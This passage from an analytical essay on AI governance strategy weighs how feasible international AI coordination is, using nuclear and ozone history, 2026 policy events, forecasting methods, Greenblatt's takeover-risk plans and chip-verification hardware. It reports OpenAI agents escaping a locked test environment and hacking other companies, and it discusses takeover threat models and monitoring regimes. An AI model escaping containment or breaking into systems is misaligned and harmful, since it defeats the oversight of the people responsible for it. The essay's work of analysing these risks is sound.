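Simmons would also ask what makes a small decision correct. If it only has to improve on the present, a long sequence of correct decisions could lead to the foothill. Watney's partial answer is to prefer steps that keep options open, make mistakes fixable and are good in as many futures as possible. For example, he wants Congress to give about $84 million a year to the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a government body that assesses AI models. He also wants an independent body to investigate AI accidents, like the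 one that investigates plane crashes. Both would be useful whether the eventual result is a treaty, a licensing law or neither.

Some steps keep one option open by closing another. If governments let chip sales continue while they study the problem, they can still decide against controls, but they may lose the chance to count the chips. Choosing between options requires some idea of where each one leads. A rough picture of several good destinations is probably more useful for this than a detailed picture of the best one.

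Watney also has an ideal, since "wise, capable institutions" are not very different from adequate ones. But his ideal is about how to make decisions, not which ones to make, so it would still apply if our views about AI changed. He also writes that if the evidence starts arriving quickly, we should be ready within a couple of years to support measures that would seem radical today.

### The uses Arbital claimed

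Yudkowsky and alexei had more modest uses in mind for their imaginary world government than setting a standard or a goal. They thought it could help people notice safety shortcuts they take only because conditions are bad, find research that might turn out to be quicker than expected, and think about a simpler problem with fewer distractions.

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy gives a real example of shortcuts. It recommends more to the industry than the company itself commits to, and the difference is more or less a list of precautions that Anthropic thinks everyone should take but doesn't promise to take alone, such as making its models safe from theft by a leading state. The list is useful even if the industry never agrees to anything, so the ideal can guide decisions even if it can't be reached.

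A company may misuse such a list by blaming its competitors for a shortcut that it would take anyway to save money. One test is whether the company supports a law that would make everyone take the precaution. A company may also misuse the list by concluding that it should restore every missing precaution by itself, because a careful company that slows down alone can increase the total risk.

Inspection equipment may take less time to develop than feared. *AI 2040* assumes that the United States and China have agreed to a verified slowdown, and works out what the inspectors would need. Scott Alexander estimates that the data-centre equipment would take a year or two. That may be optimistic, but it is far less than the decades that someone dismissing such a slowdown might assume. The research could be worthwhile even if the slowdown is out of reach, because a national regulator could use much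 of the same equipment to enforce a licensing law. The chance of getting a treaty would matter a great deal if the equipment were useful only under one.

*AI 2040* also shows how removing distractions can help. No rival in its story was about to overtake anyone, so the choice of where to hold AI during the five-year pause could depend on which level would help safety researchers most without being too dangerous. That question is just as interesting if the slowdown never happens.

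But not everything we learn from the simpler problem, which leaves out rivals, applies to the real one. The level of AI that is most useful for safety research probably doesn't depend much on whether a developer has rivals. How long the developer can stay at that level depends almost entirely on them, so a company with a lead of a few months can't copy a five-year pause.

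## How quickly can an institution that looks out of reach come within reach?

A five-year pause would require governments to do things that most people in AI safety long assumed they never would. In *Let's think about slowing down AI* (2022), Katja Grace of the research group AI Impacts argued that they had not examined this assumption. She had watched people spend a decade and a half trying to design a perfectly good superintelligence. When somebody suggested preventing dangerous AI from being built at all, the same people called it unrealistic because it would require coordinating a great many others.

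Grace mainly objected to this double standard. Slowing AI is difficult, but it isn't obviously harder than building a safe machine that could take over the world before anyone else builds an unsafe one. Grace had no strong view on whether any particular slowdown was a good idea, and asked only that people think about slowdowns before ruling them out.

The essay lists valuable technologies that people have held back out of caution. American regulators banned human trials of strep A vaccines from the 1970s to the 2000s, while the infection killed about 500,000 people a year. The first biologists to recombine DNA organised a moratorium on their own work. Progress can be slow even when nobody objects. Alexander Fleming noticed in 1928 that a mould killed bacteria, but nobody made a serious attempt to turn it into a drug until 1939.

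This is good evidence that commercial pressure is weaker than people think, but it is less useful as evidence about rivalry between countries, because a country that does without a vaccine doesn't fall behind its enemies. Grace's best example is the genetic modification of humans, which could make a country more competitive. Hardly anyone pursues it, though no treaty binds every country. But any advantage would take a generation to appear, while a lead in AI can matter within months.

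Grace also thinks people have too grand an idea of coordination, picturing a world government or a prisoner's dilemma in which everybody must resist temptation forever. Yet the whole world coordinates on not eating sand, simply because people know it would do them no good. If developers were sure that a superintelligence would kill them too, they would refrain from building it for much the same reason. On this view, evidence about the danger could achieve some of what people expect from treaties.

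Grace showed that people had not examined the question, which doesn't tell us what they would have found if they had. To learn how far we can trust judgments that something is impossible, we have to look at cases where we now know whether those judgments were right.

### The atomic bomb, 1946

International control of atomic energy looked possible at first. In November 1945, three months after Hiroshima, the leaders of the United States, Britain and Canada called for a United Nations commission on it. In January 1946 the General Assembly created one in its first resolution, and the Soviet Union voted in favour.

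A plan, the Acheson-Lilienthal Report, was ready within weeks. Consultants including Robert Oppenheimer, who had directed the Los Alamos laboratory, wrote most of it. They argued that inspections alone would fail, because a country could divert material from its power stations to bombs and would have strong reason to mislead the inspectors. They therefore proposed that an international authority own the uranium mines and run the dangerous plants itself. Anyone else caught mining uranium would then clearly be breaking the rules.

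The financier Bernard Baruch presented an amended version to the commission on 14 June 1946. He added punishments for violators and insisted that no great power could veto them. The United States would give up its bombs only once the system was working. Five days later the Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, proposed the opposite order, in which states would ban and destroy the weapons first and discuss controls later, with the veto intact. Each side was asking the other to disarm or open its territory before receiving any assurance in return.

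In December the commission approved the American plan by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining. But the plan could not work without Soviet consent. The commission gave up in the summer of 1949, and in August the Soviet Union tested a bomb.

Historians disagree about whether better terms would have saved the plan. Stalin had ordered a crash programme to build a bomb in August 1945, so perhaps no terms would have. The Americans had also misjudged how much time they had, and negotiators who think they have plenty of time can hold out for everything they want. General Leslie Groves, who ran the Manhattan Project, thought the Soviet Union might need twenty years to build a bomb, but it took four.

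The weaker institutions that Watney cites came much later. The Non-Proliferation Treaty, which opened for signature in 1968, left states in charge of their own reactors but subject to inspection, the arrangement the consultants had thought inadequate. It has worked better than many people feared. In 1963 President Kennedy said he could imagine a president in the 1970s facing 15, 20 or 25 nuclear powers, but there were no more than eight by the end of the 1970s. The Baruch Plan was infeasible in 1946, but anyone who concluded then that states would never accept inspectors in their nuclear plants would have been proved wrong about 22 years later.

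### The ozone layer, 1987

In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland warned that chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), gases then used in refrigerators and spray cans, could destroy the ozone that shields the earth from ultraviolet light. The United States banned them from most spray cans in 1978. European governments, whose companies exported a lot of CFCs, resisted going further. In March 1985 governments signed a convention in Vienna that committed them to research and cooperation but did not require them to limit CFCs.

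Richard Benedick, who led the American negotiators, later recalled that most observers inside and outside government had thought an agreement to regulate CFCs would be impossible. But in May 1985, soon after Vienna, British scientists reported a hole in the ozone layer over Antarctica. In 1986 American manufacturers came out in favour of international limits, partly because they feared that Congress would otherwise restrict them but not their foreign competitors. DuPont, the largest producer, had largely dropped its search for substitutes in the early 1980s, but now said it could have them in about five years if regulation created a market.

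Twenty-four countries and the European Community signed the Montreal Protocol nine months after formal negotiations began in December 1986. They agreed to halve their use of the main CFCs by the end of the 1990s. Three years after the signing, they agreed to eliminate these CFCs, and every member of the United Nations eventually joined the protocol. The negotiators acted before the measurements that firmly tied the ozone hole to CFCs were published.

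Nine months is very quick, but the negotiators already had the Vienna Convention to build on, more than ten years of atmospheric science, some experience of national bans, and substitutes that chemists roughly knew how to make. The treaty came thirteen years after the first warning.

The Montreal Protocol also suited the country that pushed hardest for it, the United States. The legal scholar Cass Sunstein reports in *Of Montreal and Kyoto* (2007) that the Environmental Protection Agency estimated the treaty would cost the United States about $21 billion. The benefits, mostly from avoided skin cancers, would be about $3.6 trillion if everyone took part and about $1.4 trillion if the United States acted alone. Because it stood to gain even by acting alone, the United States was not in a prisoner's dilemma. The treaty made it costly for other countries to stay out by restricting trade in CFCs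 with those that didn't join.

People who expected climate change to go the same way were disappointed. In July 1997 the US Senate voted 95 to 0 against any climate treaty that bound rich countries without binding poor ones. Diplomats agreed the Kyoto Protocol that December, and the United States never ratified it. The people who called it infeasible were right in this case, and they could have predicted the outcome from the Senate vote.

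A few companies make the advanced chips that AI needs, just as a few companies made the CFCs that damaged the ozone layer, and this makes limits easier to check. But as with the bomb, the governments that would have to agree are military rivals, and neither believes it would gain by holding back alone. How closely AI follows the ozone case depends partly on how dangerous those governments come to think AI is.

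### Windows

*Agendas, Alternatives, and Public Policies* (1984), by the political scientist John Kingdon, offers one explanation of such sudden movement, based on 247 interviews with people who worked on American health and transport policy. Kingdon described three streams that run mostly independently. In one, people come to see a condition as a problem. In another, specialists develop and criticise proposals, often for years while nobody listens. The third is politics, including elections, public mood and pressure from organised interests. A policy window opens when a problem becomes urgent or the politics shift, and someone with a proposal ready can then join the three streams. Windows usually close quickly, because officials feel they have dealt with the problem, fail to deal with it, or move on to something else.

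For ozone, all three streams met in 1986 and 1987. In 1946 there was an urgent problem and a worked-out proposal, but no political support in Moscow. Kingdon was writing about a single government, whereas an international agreement needs a window to be open in several capitals at once. If windows in two capitals are each open a fifth of the time, independently, both are open only 4 percent of the time. A shock that frightens both governments at once raises that figure substantially.

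The economist Milton Friedman made a similar point in 1982, in a new preface to *Capitalism and Freedom*. He thought that only a crisis brings real change, and that what people do in a crisis depends on which ideas are already available. He concluded that economists should develop alternatives and keep them alive until "the politically impossible becomes the politically inevitable". Friedman had argued for floating exchange rates in 1953, and the major economies adopted them in 1973, when the system of fixed rates broke down.

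The value of having ideas ready before a crisis is easy to overstate, because we remember the ones that were adopted. The Acheson-Lilienthal Report was available during one of the greatest shocks in history, and it was never put into effect. A crisis can also lead people to adopt a bad idea because it is ready. Preparation seems close to necessary for a quick agreement, but far from sufficient.

### From July to December 2026

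Several events in 2026 seemed to create an opportunity for coordination on AI. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) traces them to 7 April, when Anthropic revealed that its Claude Mythos model had found security flaws that had gone unnoticed for nearly two decades. On 4 June Anthropic became the first frontier developer to call explicitly for a globally coordinated way to pause. On 21 July OpenAI revealed that its agents had escaped a locked test environment and hacked at least two other companies, including Hugging Face, which hosts AI models.

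A week later employees of the AI companies published "Pacing the Frontier", the letter that had encouraged Kokotajlo. It had 1,134 signatures on the first day, according to SiliconANGLE's *AI researchers call for new tools that can slow automated model development* (2026), and Amodei's was one of them. The signatories asked the American government to help build tools for slowing AI development if that ever became necessary, a much smaller request than asking it to slow development. OpenAI supported the effort in a statement that thezvi reproduces in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, saying that AI development may one day accelerate so much that the world will need to pace it.

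In September Amodei went further, writing in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) that companies must slow the rate at which they improve their models. He had thought a pause made little sense in 2023, because researchers could learn little about the dangers of strong models from the weak ones that existed then. He wrote that he had changed his mind because AI had begun to speed up its own development and because the OpenAI agents had behaved in a way that could be catastrophic in more capable systems. He feared that within 6 to 12 months a similar swarm might be able to take over the whole internet.

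Amodei proposed three steps. Each company would give outside evaluators the sort of access its employees have, companies in democracies would agree on common standards and limits, and democratic governments would try to reach an understanding with authoritarian ones. Anthropic committed itself to the first step at once. *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (Karpf, 2026) reports that Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk responded favourably, as did Hassabis. Karpf was less impressed, pointing out that Anthropic was winning the race it wanted to slow and was about to sell shares to the public. Such approval is easy for a rival to give, but it makes it harder for the same people to say later that nobody in the industry would accept a slower pace.

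President Trump's position is harder to follow. On 13 September he warned against slowing AI down but was not against some guardrails (Duster, 2026, *Trump warns against slowing down AI*). The next day he called himself "the Hoax Buster" and dismissed the idea that AI would destroy the world, in posts that RTL Today's *Truth Social posts* (2026) quotes. ABC News' *Trump calls AI risks a 'hoax'* (2026) reports that he also claimed to be a sufficient guardrail himself.

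Fifteen days after the "hoax" posts, Trump and the leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Musk's xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence ("super intelligence" is his administration's term for AI). *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes the accord's four layers. Companies should monitor their models during training and deployment, have an internal team check that the monitoring works, have an outside auditor check it too, and have independent board members oversee all of this. The accord creates no legal requirements. Trump called it "morally binding", while Amodei called it only "a start" (Basu, 2026, *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*).

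Trump then set up a task force to report within 120 days on the risks and opportunities of AI, and to prevent "overregulation", according to AFP's *White House AI Task Force Will Prevent 'Overregulation'* (2026). On 9 November, Reuters' *Trump says AI risks can be managed, signals openness to guardrails* (2026) reported that he again sounded open to safeguards. Ten days later, Bloomberg reported, he told foreign leaders that "we oppose any form of robust regulation". His statements are better read as one fairly steady view, expressed in very different moods, that companies may police themselves and governments shouldn't do it for them. People have described him as moving from "hoax" to guardrails, but he had been open to guardrails the day before he talked of a hoax.

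Other governments also issued statements. On 9 November six countries, including France and Canada, and ten companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft, signed the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security. They promised outside testing "where appropriate" and said they would share warnings about serious incidents. The Next Web reported in *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call, but safety group says it lacks teeth* (2026) that the call has no deadlines or common limits on risk, and that the United States, China, Google and Meta did not sign. On 23 November António Guterres, the UN secretary-general, called on countries to develop a global framework with independent oversight within a year, according to Al Jazeera. He has no power to enforce that deadline.

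The White House accord gained deadlines on 3 December. By the end of the month each company is to form its internal team, hire its outside auditor and announce a timetable for technical controls. By 31 January 2027 it should have minimum internal standards for those controls and aim to have held a meeting of the board committee. But Stan (2026) points out in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* that the auditors have no deadline for finishing. A company can meet the December deadline by signing a contract, so there is an obvious danger of copying the form of an institution without its function.

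| Event | Kind of commitment | What it added |
|---|---|---|
| Employees' letter, 28 July | Words | Over 1,100 insiders asked in public for the means to slow down |
| Amodei's call, 12 September | Words, and a promise by one company | Outside evaluators inside Anthropic |
| White House accord, 29 September | Voluntary promise by six companies | Audits and board oversight, but no limit on pace |
| Paris Call, 9 November | Voluntary promise by six countries and ten companies | Some testing and shared warnings |
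| Guterres's appeal, 23 November | Words | A target date of November 2027 |
| Accord deadlines, 3 December | Voluntary promise with dates | Something outsiders can check |

None of these created an enforceable duty. In the United States, state law comes closest. Since January 2026, California has been able to fine large frontier developers that fail to publish a safety framework or report serious incidents, but its legislature passed that law before any of this happened.

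All this made a good deal of progress toward companies admitting outsiders to check on their safety work. The main American developers signed a promise nine weeks after the letter and took nine more weeks to put dates on it. There was very little progress toward a verified slowdown, which needs information, a way to check it and the power to stop a project. The auditors may eventually supply some of the information and checking, but only for American companies, and nobody has agreed to give anyone the power to stop a project.

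### Keeping score

Forecasts would be a better test than impressions, if they have dates and probabilities. The usual way to grade them is the Brier score, which is the square of the difference between the probability and the result, counted as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. Lower scores are better. A 5 percent forecast scores 0.9025 if the event happens and 0.0025 if it doesn't, while a 20 percent forecast scores 0.64 or 0.04.

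Most published forecasts about AI agreements can't be graded yet. The Metaculus estimate of a 39.9 percent chance that the United States restricts computing capacity before 2050 works out at roughly 2 percent a year, and it may be decades before anyone can show it was wrong. *AI 2040* gives its own plan low odds, but the deal it describes isn't due until 2029. Campbell's view that a narrow deal between Trump and Xi was possible looks good so far, but it came without a probability, and a claim that something is possible is hard to prove wrong.

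Treating the latest news as a forecast would have made readers too pessimistic about promises and too optimistic about law. When Trump postponed signing an order on AI oversight in May, a reader might have concluded that the idea was dead. He signed a similar order less than two weeks later, on 2 June, as O'Brien (2026) reported in *Trump killed his own AI order*. A reader who took the "hoax" posts as final would have failed to predict the accord. A reader who took the accord as the beginning of firm federal regulation would have been disappointed by 19 November.

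We can also use the Brier score to work out when it is reasonable to be very pessimistic. Suppose we forecast a long series of arrangements that look out of reach, and give every one of them the same chance, either 5 percent or 20 percent. Saying 5 percent scores better if fewer than one in eight of them come about, and worse if more do. Nobody has a good count of how often such arrangements come about, and we can't estimate it from the famous cases, because we remember the Montreal Protocol better than the many proposals that failed.

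### How wide are the error bars?

Calling a plan infeasible is of little use without specifying a time frame. To illustrate with invented figures, suppose that in any given year there is a 10 percent chance that a frightening accident or other shock creates an opportunity for governments to act, and a 20 percent chance that they then adopt a well-prepared plan. The plan has a 2 percent chance of adoption each year, so anyone who calls it infeasible that year will nearly always be right. Over ten years, however, its chance is about 18 percent. If nobody has prepared the plan, and the chance of adoption when the opportunity comes is only 5 percent, the ten-year chance falls to about 5 percent.

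The error bars should also depend on the kind of commitment. For public statements and voluntary promises, they should be very wide, even over a few months. Giving the accord less than a 10 percent chance on 14 September would have been rash, however silly it sounded that day. Forecasters can often be confident that a law binding companies won't pass this year, because they can count the votes, as in the Senate in 1997. A verified agreement between rivals probably has only a 1 or 2 percent chance in the coming year. Over a decade, though, anyone who puts the chance below 5 percent needs a strong argument that no shock could change the governments' minds, and such arguments have a poor record.

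The same caution applies to good news. In January 1946 every member of the United Nations voted to put atomic energy under some kind of international control, but within a year the plan had effectively failed. When rivals agree in principle but haven't settled who gives up what first, we should probably think a working institution is less likely than not to follow.

For AI, both the politics and the timing are uncertain. If superintelligence would otherwise arrive in 2030, a process that takes thirteen years from first warning to treaty is far too slow, but one that takes nine months from opening talks to signature is easily fast enough. Which figure applies depends largely on how much preliminary work people have done when the talks begin.

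## How should effort be divided between likely and unlikely political conditions?

People who work on AI risk have to decide how much to prepare for political conditions that probably won't come about. A researcher who spends next year designing inspections for a treaty can't spend it making a company's next model safer. The inspections may be useless if there is no treaty, but the company's hurried safety fixes may hardly matter if there is one.

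### Five levels of political will

*Plans A, B, C, and D for misalignment risk* (Greenblatt, 2025), published nine months before *AI 2040*, sorts strategies by the political will they require. With more political will, developers have more time to work on safety before AI could take over.

Under Greenblatt's Plan A, strong international cooperation allows about ten years of heavy spending on safety while AI abilities increase slowly. Under Plan B, the US government secures one to three years. Under Plan C, the leading company uses its lead of two to nine months to work on safety, then quickly hands the work over to AI systems, even if the arrangements are rough. Under Plan D, the company shows little interest in safety. A small team with some computing power and almost no extra time tries to get as much safety research as it can out of the AI systems and to prepare a plausibly safe handover.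 Under Plan E, hardly anyone makes an effort on safety.

Charbel-Raphael, a critic of the scheme, put Greenblatt's estimates in a table and multiplied the probability of each condition by the risk of a takeover under that condition.

| Plan | Extra time for safety | Probability | Takeover risk | Share of total risk, in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: international cooperation | about 10 years | 5% | 7% | 0.35 |
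| B: US government backing | 1–3 years | 10% | 13% | 1.30 |
| C: leading company spends its lead | 2–9 months | 25% | 20% | 5.00 |
| D: a small team cares | almost none | 45% | 45% | 20.25 |
| E: hardly anyone cares | none | 15% | 75% | 11.25 |
| Total | | 100% | | 38.15 |

Greenblatt concludes that people should work mainly on Plans C and D. Plan D alone accounts for more than half of the total risk. Plan E accounts for over twice as much risk as Plan C, but a new safety method is of little use at a company where nobody will apply it, so Greenblatt advises increasing political will under Plan E instead.

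Charbel-Raphael doubts the figure for Plan B, because Chinese developers could use the one to three years to catch up. Greenblatt's brief reply mentioned sabotaging Chinese AI companies. Charbel-Raphael then asked Claude to estimate the risk again and got about 27 percent instead of 13. This is weak evidence, since Claude was mostly weighing the same arguments. The change would add only 1.4 points to the total, but it would make Plan B riskier than Plan C, which gives researchers much less time. So anyone who accepts the objection should probably raise the figure for Plan C too, as Claude did.

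### What a piece of work is worth

Greenblatt's advice fits a general rule. Let p be the chance of a condition, and let u measure how well things go in it, for instance the chance of avoiding a takeover. Write p′ and u′ for the same figures after somebody has done a piece of work. Adding up over all the conditions, the work is worth

Σ p × (u′ − u) + Σ (p′ − p) × u′

The first sum is the difference the work makes in each condition, weighted by how likely that condition is. The second sum is the gain from making better conditions more likely.

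A project that removes a tenth of the takeover risk in just one of Greenblatt's conditions would reduce total risk nearly 60 times as much under Plan D as under Greenblatt's Plan A. Under Plan D, the risk would fall by 4.5 percentage points, and the condition has a 45 percent chance, so total risk would fall by about 2 points. Under Plan A, the risk would fall by 0.7 points, and the condition has a 5 percent chance, so total risk would fall by about 0.035 points.

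An unlikely condition can still deserve most of the effort if the work makes a much bigger difference there. Imagine a funder with ten research teams and only two possible conditions, cooperation with a 10 percent chance and a race with a 90 percent chance. In the first example below, governments that cooperate would urgently need inspection equipment that nobody else is developing, while companies in a race would ignore most of what a safety team gave them. In the second, cooperating governments would hire thousands of engineers, who would soon repeat anything a team did now, while racing companies would gladly adopt cheap safety methods. (All the figures are invented.)

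| Example | Condition the team prepares for | Chance | Cut in risk if it happens | Expected cut |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scarce equipment | Cooperation | 10% | 2 points | 0.20 points |
| Scarce equipment | Race | 90% | 0.1 points | 0.09 points |
| Easily repeated work | Cooperation | 10% | 0.2 points | 0.02 points |
| Easily repeated work | Race | 90% | 0.3 points | 0.27 points |

A team should prepare for the 10 percent world only if its work would make more than nine times as much difference there as in the 90 percent world. The first example meets this condition, with a factor of 20, but the second does not.

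These figures are for the first team assigned to each condition. Later teams usually achieve less, because the earlier ones have done the easiest and most useful work. If four teams achieve twice as much as one, the funder in the first example should assign eight teams to cooperation and two to the race. In the second example all ten should still work on the race, because even the tenth team there is worth about 0.04 points, twice as much as the first team on cooperation.

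Diminishing returns also mean that the funder has to consider what others fund. If other funders already support eight teams on the scarce equipment and none on the race, a ninth equipment team would add only about 0.03 points. The next team should then work on the race, even though the equipment is still the more valuable project overall.

### Work that helps in every condition

Some work avoids most of this choice because it helps with or without cooperation. Suppose another team could cut the risk by 0.15 points in either case. In the first example, a first team on the equipment is worth more, at 0.20 points. But if the chance of cooperation is really 5 percent, the equipment team is worth only 0.10 points, less than the general work. Nobody knows these probabilities very well, so work that doesn't depend on them has a considerable advantage.

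Winter and Bullock (2026) recommend policies of this kind in *Radical Optionality*. They want governments to build capacity now to deal with AI, while avoiding overregulation in the short term. Officials who understand frontier models would be useful both for enforcing a treaty and for responding to an accident during a race.

A single plan can also prepare for more than one condition. *We need breadth-first AI safety plans* recommends plans with several routes to success, and gives Google's safety plan as a partial example. Google tries to train models that don't pursue harmful goals, and to limit the damage if a model pursues them anyway. If a plan has three independent routes, each with a 50% chance of failing, the chance that all three fail is one in eight. However, the routes may fail together, because a company too rushed to train its models carefully may also be too rushed to monitor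 them.

### Changing the conditions

*The current bottleneck is political will, not research* (2026), by the head of a think tank that lobbies officials about AI, objects that Greenblatt's scheme treats political will as fixed even though people can change it. In the rule's terms, the scheme neglects the second sum.

By Greenblatt's 2025 estimates, moving one percentage point of probability from Plan D to international cooperation would reduce the total risk by 0.38 points. Technical researchers would have to cut the risk under Plan D from 45 percent to about 44 to achieve the same reduction. Greenblatt now puts the risk under cooperation at about 19 percent instead of 7, so the same shift would reduce the total risk by 0.26 points.

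Smaller political shifts matter too. In the 2025 estimates, the risk falls by 30 points between Plan E and Plan D and by 25 between Plan D and Plan C, but by only 13 between Plan C and international cooperation. On these figures, getting companies to care matters most. Lifland's estimates in *AI 2040*, which define the plans somewhat differently, suggest that a verified slowdown reduces the risk about three times as much as a company spending its lead. Someone who trusts Lifland's figures therefore has more reason to lobby governments, unless governments are much harder to persuade than companies.

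It is difficult to measure how hard political conditions are to change. *The current bottleneck* counts about 40 members of Congress who have publicly discussed loss of control or AI as capable as humans, up from a handful in early 2023, but only about three who have gone much further. These include Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal, who introduced a bill to require tests of frontier models.

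It also reports that American AI governance has about 3.6 researchers for every advocate, and suggests having at least as many advocates as researchers, perhaps three times as many. Its most interesting reason is that a second researcher who makes the same discovery adds little, while officials often ignore a warning until they have heard it from several independent people. If so, the first few advocates may achieve almost nothing and the next few a great deal, so a funder who spreads money thinly over many countries may waste most of it. The post discloses that its author has an interest in this conclusion, and most of its evidence comes from the author's own meetings.

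Advocacy can also make good political conditions less likely. Richard Ngo has warned that people who raise the alarm without concrete proposals may encourage others to race or to found new AI companies. The post replies that advocates now have many such proposals. Dean Ball, who takes superintelligence fairly seriously, fears that hasty action would lock in bad rules. How much this should worry an advocate depends largely on how dangerous the default path is.

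MIRI reached a similar conclusion about its own work in 2024, when it said that policy and communications would probably take priority over research. This makes sense for an organisation that expects technical work to achieve very little in the time available, because the first sum is then nearly zero and most of the remaining value comes from changing the political conditions.

### Convenient assumptions

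Yudkowsky set out MIRI's pessimism in April 2022, in a post announcing a new "Death with Dignity" strategy. The announcement was an April Fool's joke, but most of the content was serious. He thought humanity would almost certainly fail to solve alignment, and that people who can't bear this tend to reason as if they lived in a more comfortable world. When they are told that a plan works only if companies cooperate, they answer that everyone is doomed otherwise, so they may as well assume cooperation.

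People who assume away one unpleasant fact usually do the same with the next. If each assumption independently has a 20 percent chance of being true, one assumption leaves them planning for 20 percent of the possibilities, two for 4 percent, and three for less than 1 percent. Yudkowsky thought a person could justify at most one such assumption, if any. He also thought that desperate schemes usually do harm, and that people who keep facing the facts are better able to use unexpected luck.

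He proposed raising the log odds of survival as a more realistic goal. The odds are the chance of surviving divided by the chance of not surviving, and each doubling of the odds earns one point of "dignity". Going from a 1 percent chance to about 2 percent therefore counts as much as going from 50 percent to about 67 percent.

Doubling the odds of survival adds about 1 percentage point if the chance starts at 1 percent, and about 17 points if it starts at 50 percent. Counting these as equal improvements may help a pessimist to keep working, but it is a poor way to divide effort. A pessimist might be 90 percent sure that the chance of survival is 1 percent, but allow a 10 percent chance that it is 50 percent. A project that doubles the odds in either case would then get about two thirds of its expected benefit from the 50 percent case. So even a convinced pessimist has reason to prefer work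 that would help if the pessimism is mistaken. The pessimist can do this without wishful thinking, as long as they still give the better case only a 10 percent chance.

### Playing to your outs

Jeffrey Ladish (2022), in *Don’t die with dignity; instead play to your outs*, accepted most of this strategy but found talk of dying demotivating. Ladish preferred an idea from the card game Magic: The Gathering. A player who is far behind will usually lose by playing safely, so it is better to work out which cards could still win the game, called outs, and play as if one of them will turn up. If safe play wins 1 game in 100 and betting on one particular card wins 5 in 100, the player should bet on the card, even though it usually won't appear.

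In a card game it doesn't matter how badly you lose, and a good player knows what is in the deck. Commenters on the post pointed out that nobody knows all the outs for AI (the ways things could still go well), so people who act on the ones they can think of may ruin others they haven't noticed. One commenter imagined a hundred people doing this separately and getting in each other's way.

The expected-value rule shows how such a bet goes wrong. Suppose a drastic scheme to force a treaty would reduce the risk by 30 points under political conditions that have a 5 percent chance of occurring, but would increase it by 2 points under all others by turning companies and officials against safety work. Weighted by probability, the scheme removes 1.5 points of risk and adds 1.9, so it does more harm than good, which someone who thinks only about the unlikely conditions won't notice.

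Ladish anticipated part of this problem and warned against relying on any one clever scheme. The post distinguishes "comfortable improbabilities" from things that have to go right if humanity is to survive. The rule explains why this distinction is useful. If no work could help in a world where superintelligence arrives next month, everyone can safely plan as though it won't. But there may well be ways to survive without Chinese consent to inspections, so planners who assume consent give up whatever they could have achieved if China refuses.

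Yudkowsky and Ladish can therefore both accept the rule of making few assumptions and counting how much each one lowers the chance that the work is useful. Suppose a project is useful only if Congress licenses large training runs (a 30 percent chance), China then agrees to matching limits (20 percent) and the inspection equipment is ready in time (50 percent). The chance of all three is 3 percent. To be the better choice, the project would have to do more than 33 times as much good under those conditions as a rival project does on average across all possible conditions. Someone who makes the three assumptions at different times, without writing them down, may never notice how unlikely the combination is.

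The worse the default path is, the stronger the case for betting on unlikely conditions. In *A Playbook for AI Risk Reduction (focused on misaligned AI)*, Karnofsky prefers a "playbook" to a plan, because a plan suggests that humanity will almost certainly fail unless several unusual things go right. Karnofsky thinks there is a real chance of avoiding an AI takeover even if the field of AI safety hardly grows. Greenblatt's estimates imply about a 62 percent chance of avoiding one. With those odds, effort should mostly go toward preserving the existing chance of success, not staking everything on unlikely conditions. This gives Greenblatt another reason to concentrate on the likelier ones.

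### Better collective reasoning as a strategy

People could try to make society better at noticing dangers and acting together, instead of preparing for good institutions or lobbying for a particular policy. *'AI for societal uplift' as a path to victory* (Raymond Douglas, 2025) argues that almost nobody wants the world to end, so if people destroy it, it will be because they reasoned badly, failed to cooperate or couldn't steer their institutions. Above some level of competence, a society could prevent nearly all disasters of its own making and put off solving alignment for as long as it needed. Douglas thinks AI could make this level reachable, and that the effort might deserve higher priority than technical alignment.

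Small improvements are useful by themselves, and people can build many of the tools without waiting for a government. Progress may also lead to more progress, since a society that reasons better is more likely to see why it should improve further. Such work would contribute to both sums in the rule, because it makes cooperation more likely and helps people make decisions during a race.

Douglas lists serious difficulties. The necessary level of competence may be very high, and governments may not adopt the tools where they matter most, as in diplomacy and democratic oversight. Some disagreements are about values, so better reasoning won't remove them. For example, a person with a dying relative may knowingly accept a large risk from AI for faster medical research. Governments would also need more power to prevent disasters, and the public would need more power over governments to prevent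 a dictatorship. Making an institution reliably serve good ends may be hard in some of the same ways as aligning an AI.

A commenter argued that somebody in 1980 who heard about both the internet and the chatbots of 2025 would probably have expected the internet to do far more for cooperation, yet it made public reasoning better in some ways and worse in others. Douglas also expects AI to have mixed effects by default, but thinks the heads of AI companies are more worried about causing extinction than the heads of social media companies are about doing harm. Douglas adds that a few firms control AI, which may make it easier to steer.

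Another commenter thought the strategy would work only if AI improves slowly enough for people to adopt the tools in time. Douglas agreed that it would fail in a very fast takeoff, but thought people were getting far less out of existing models than they could. The tasks most likely to need stronger models, such as international negotiation and oversight of AI companies, also involve relatively few people.

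This last point seems the strongest part of the case, because a few hundred negotiators and inspectors could adopt a tool much faster than a whole society. But even they might ignore its advice. In *AI 2040* politicians learn to trust AI forecasters, but *The current bottleneck is political will, not research* observes that people in power mostly ignore human forecasters with good records, and doubts that AI will by default speed up the slow human process of reaching agreement. A funder could test this fairly cheaply by giving some officials a forecasting tool and checking whether it ever changes their decisions.

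## How can a distant good arrangement be tied to a decision open today?

A funder may decide to spend a tenth of its money preparing for an AI treaty and still not know what to spend it on. Planners have several methods for moving from a distant arrangement to a choice they can make this year. These methods are easiest to compare when applied to the same decision, such as whether to fund hardware now that could verify a slowdown in AI development.

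### The hardware

A foreign inspector at a data centre wants to know whether the chips are training a new model or only running an old one for customers, but the owner doesn't want the inspector to see the model or the customers' conversations. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues, 2026) proposes putting a network tap on every cable between the chips and the outside world. The tap computes a hash of the data passing through, a short code that would change if anyone altered the data. An auditor can later pick some of the codes and require the owner to send the original data to a secure facility, which checks them without exposing them.

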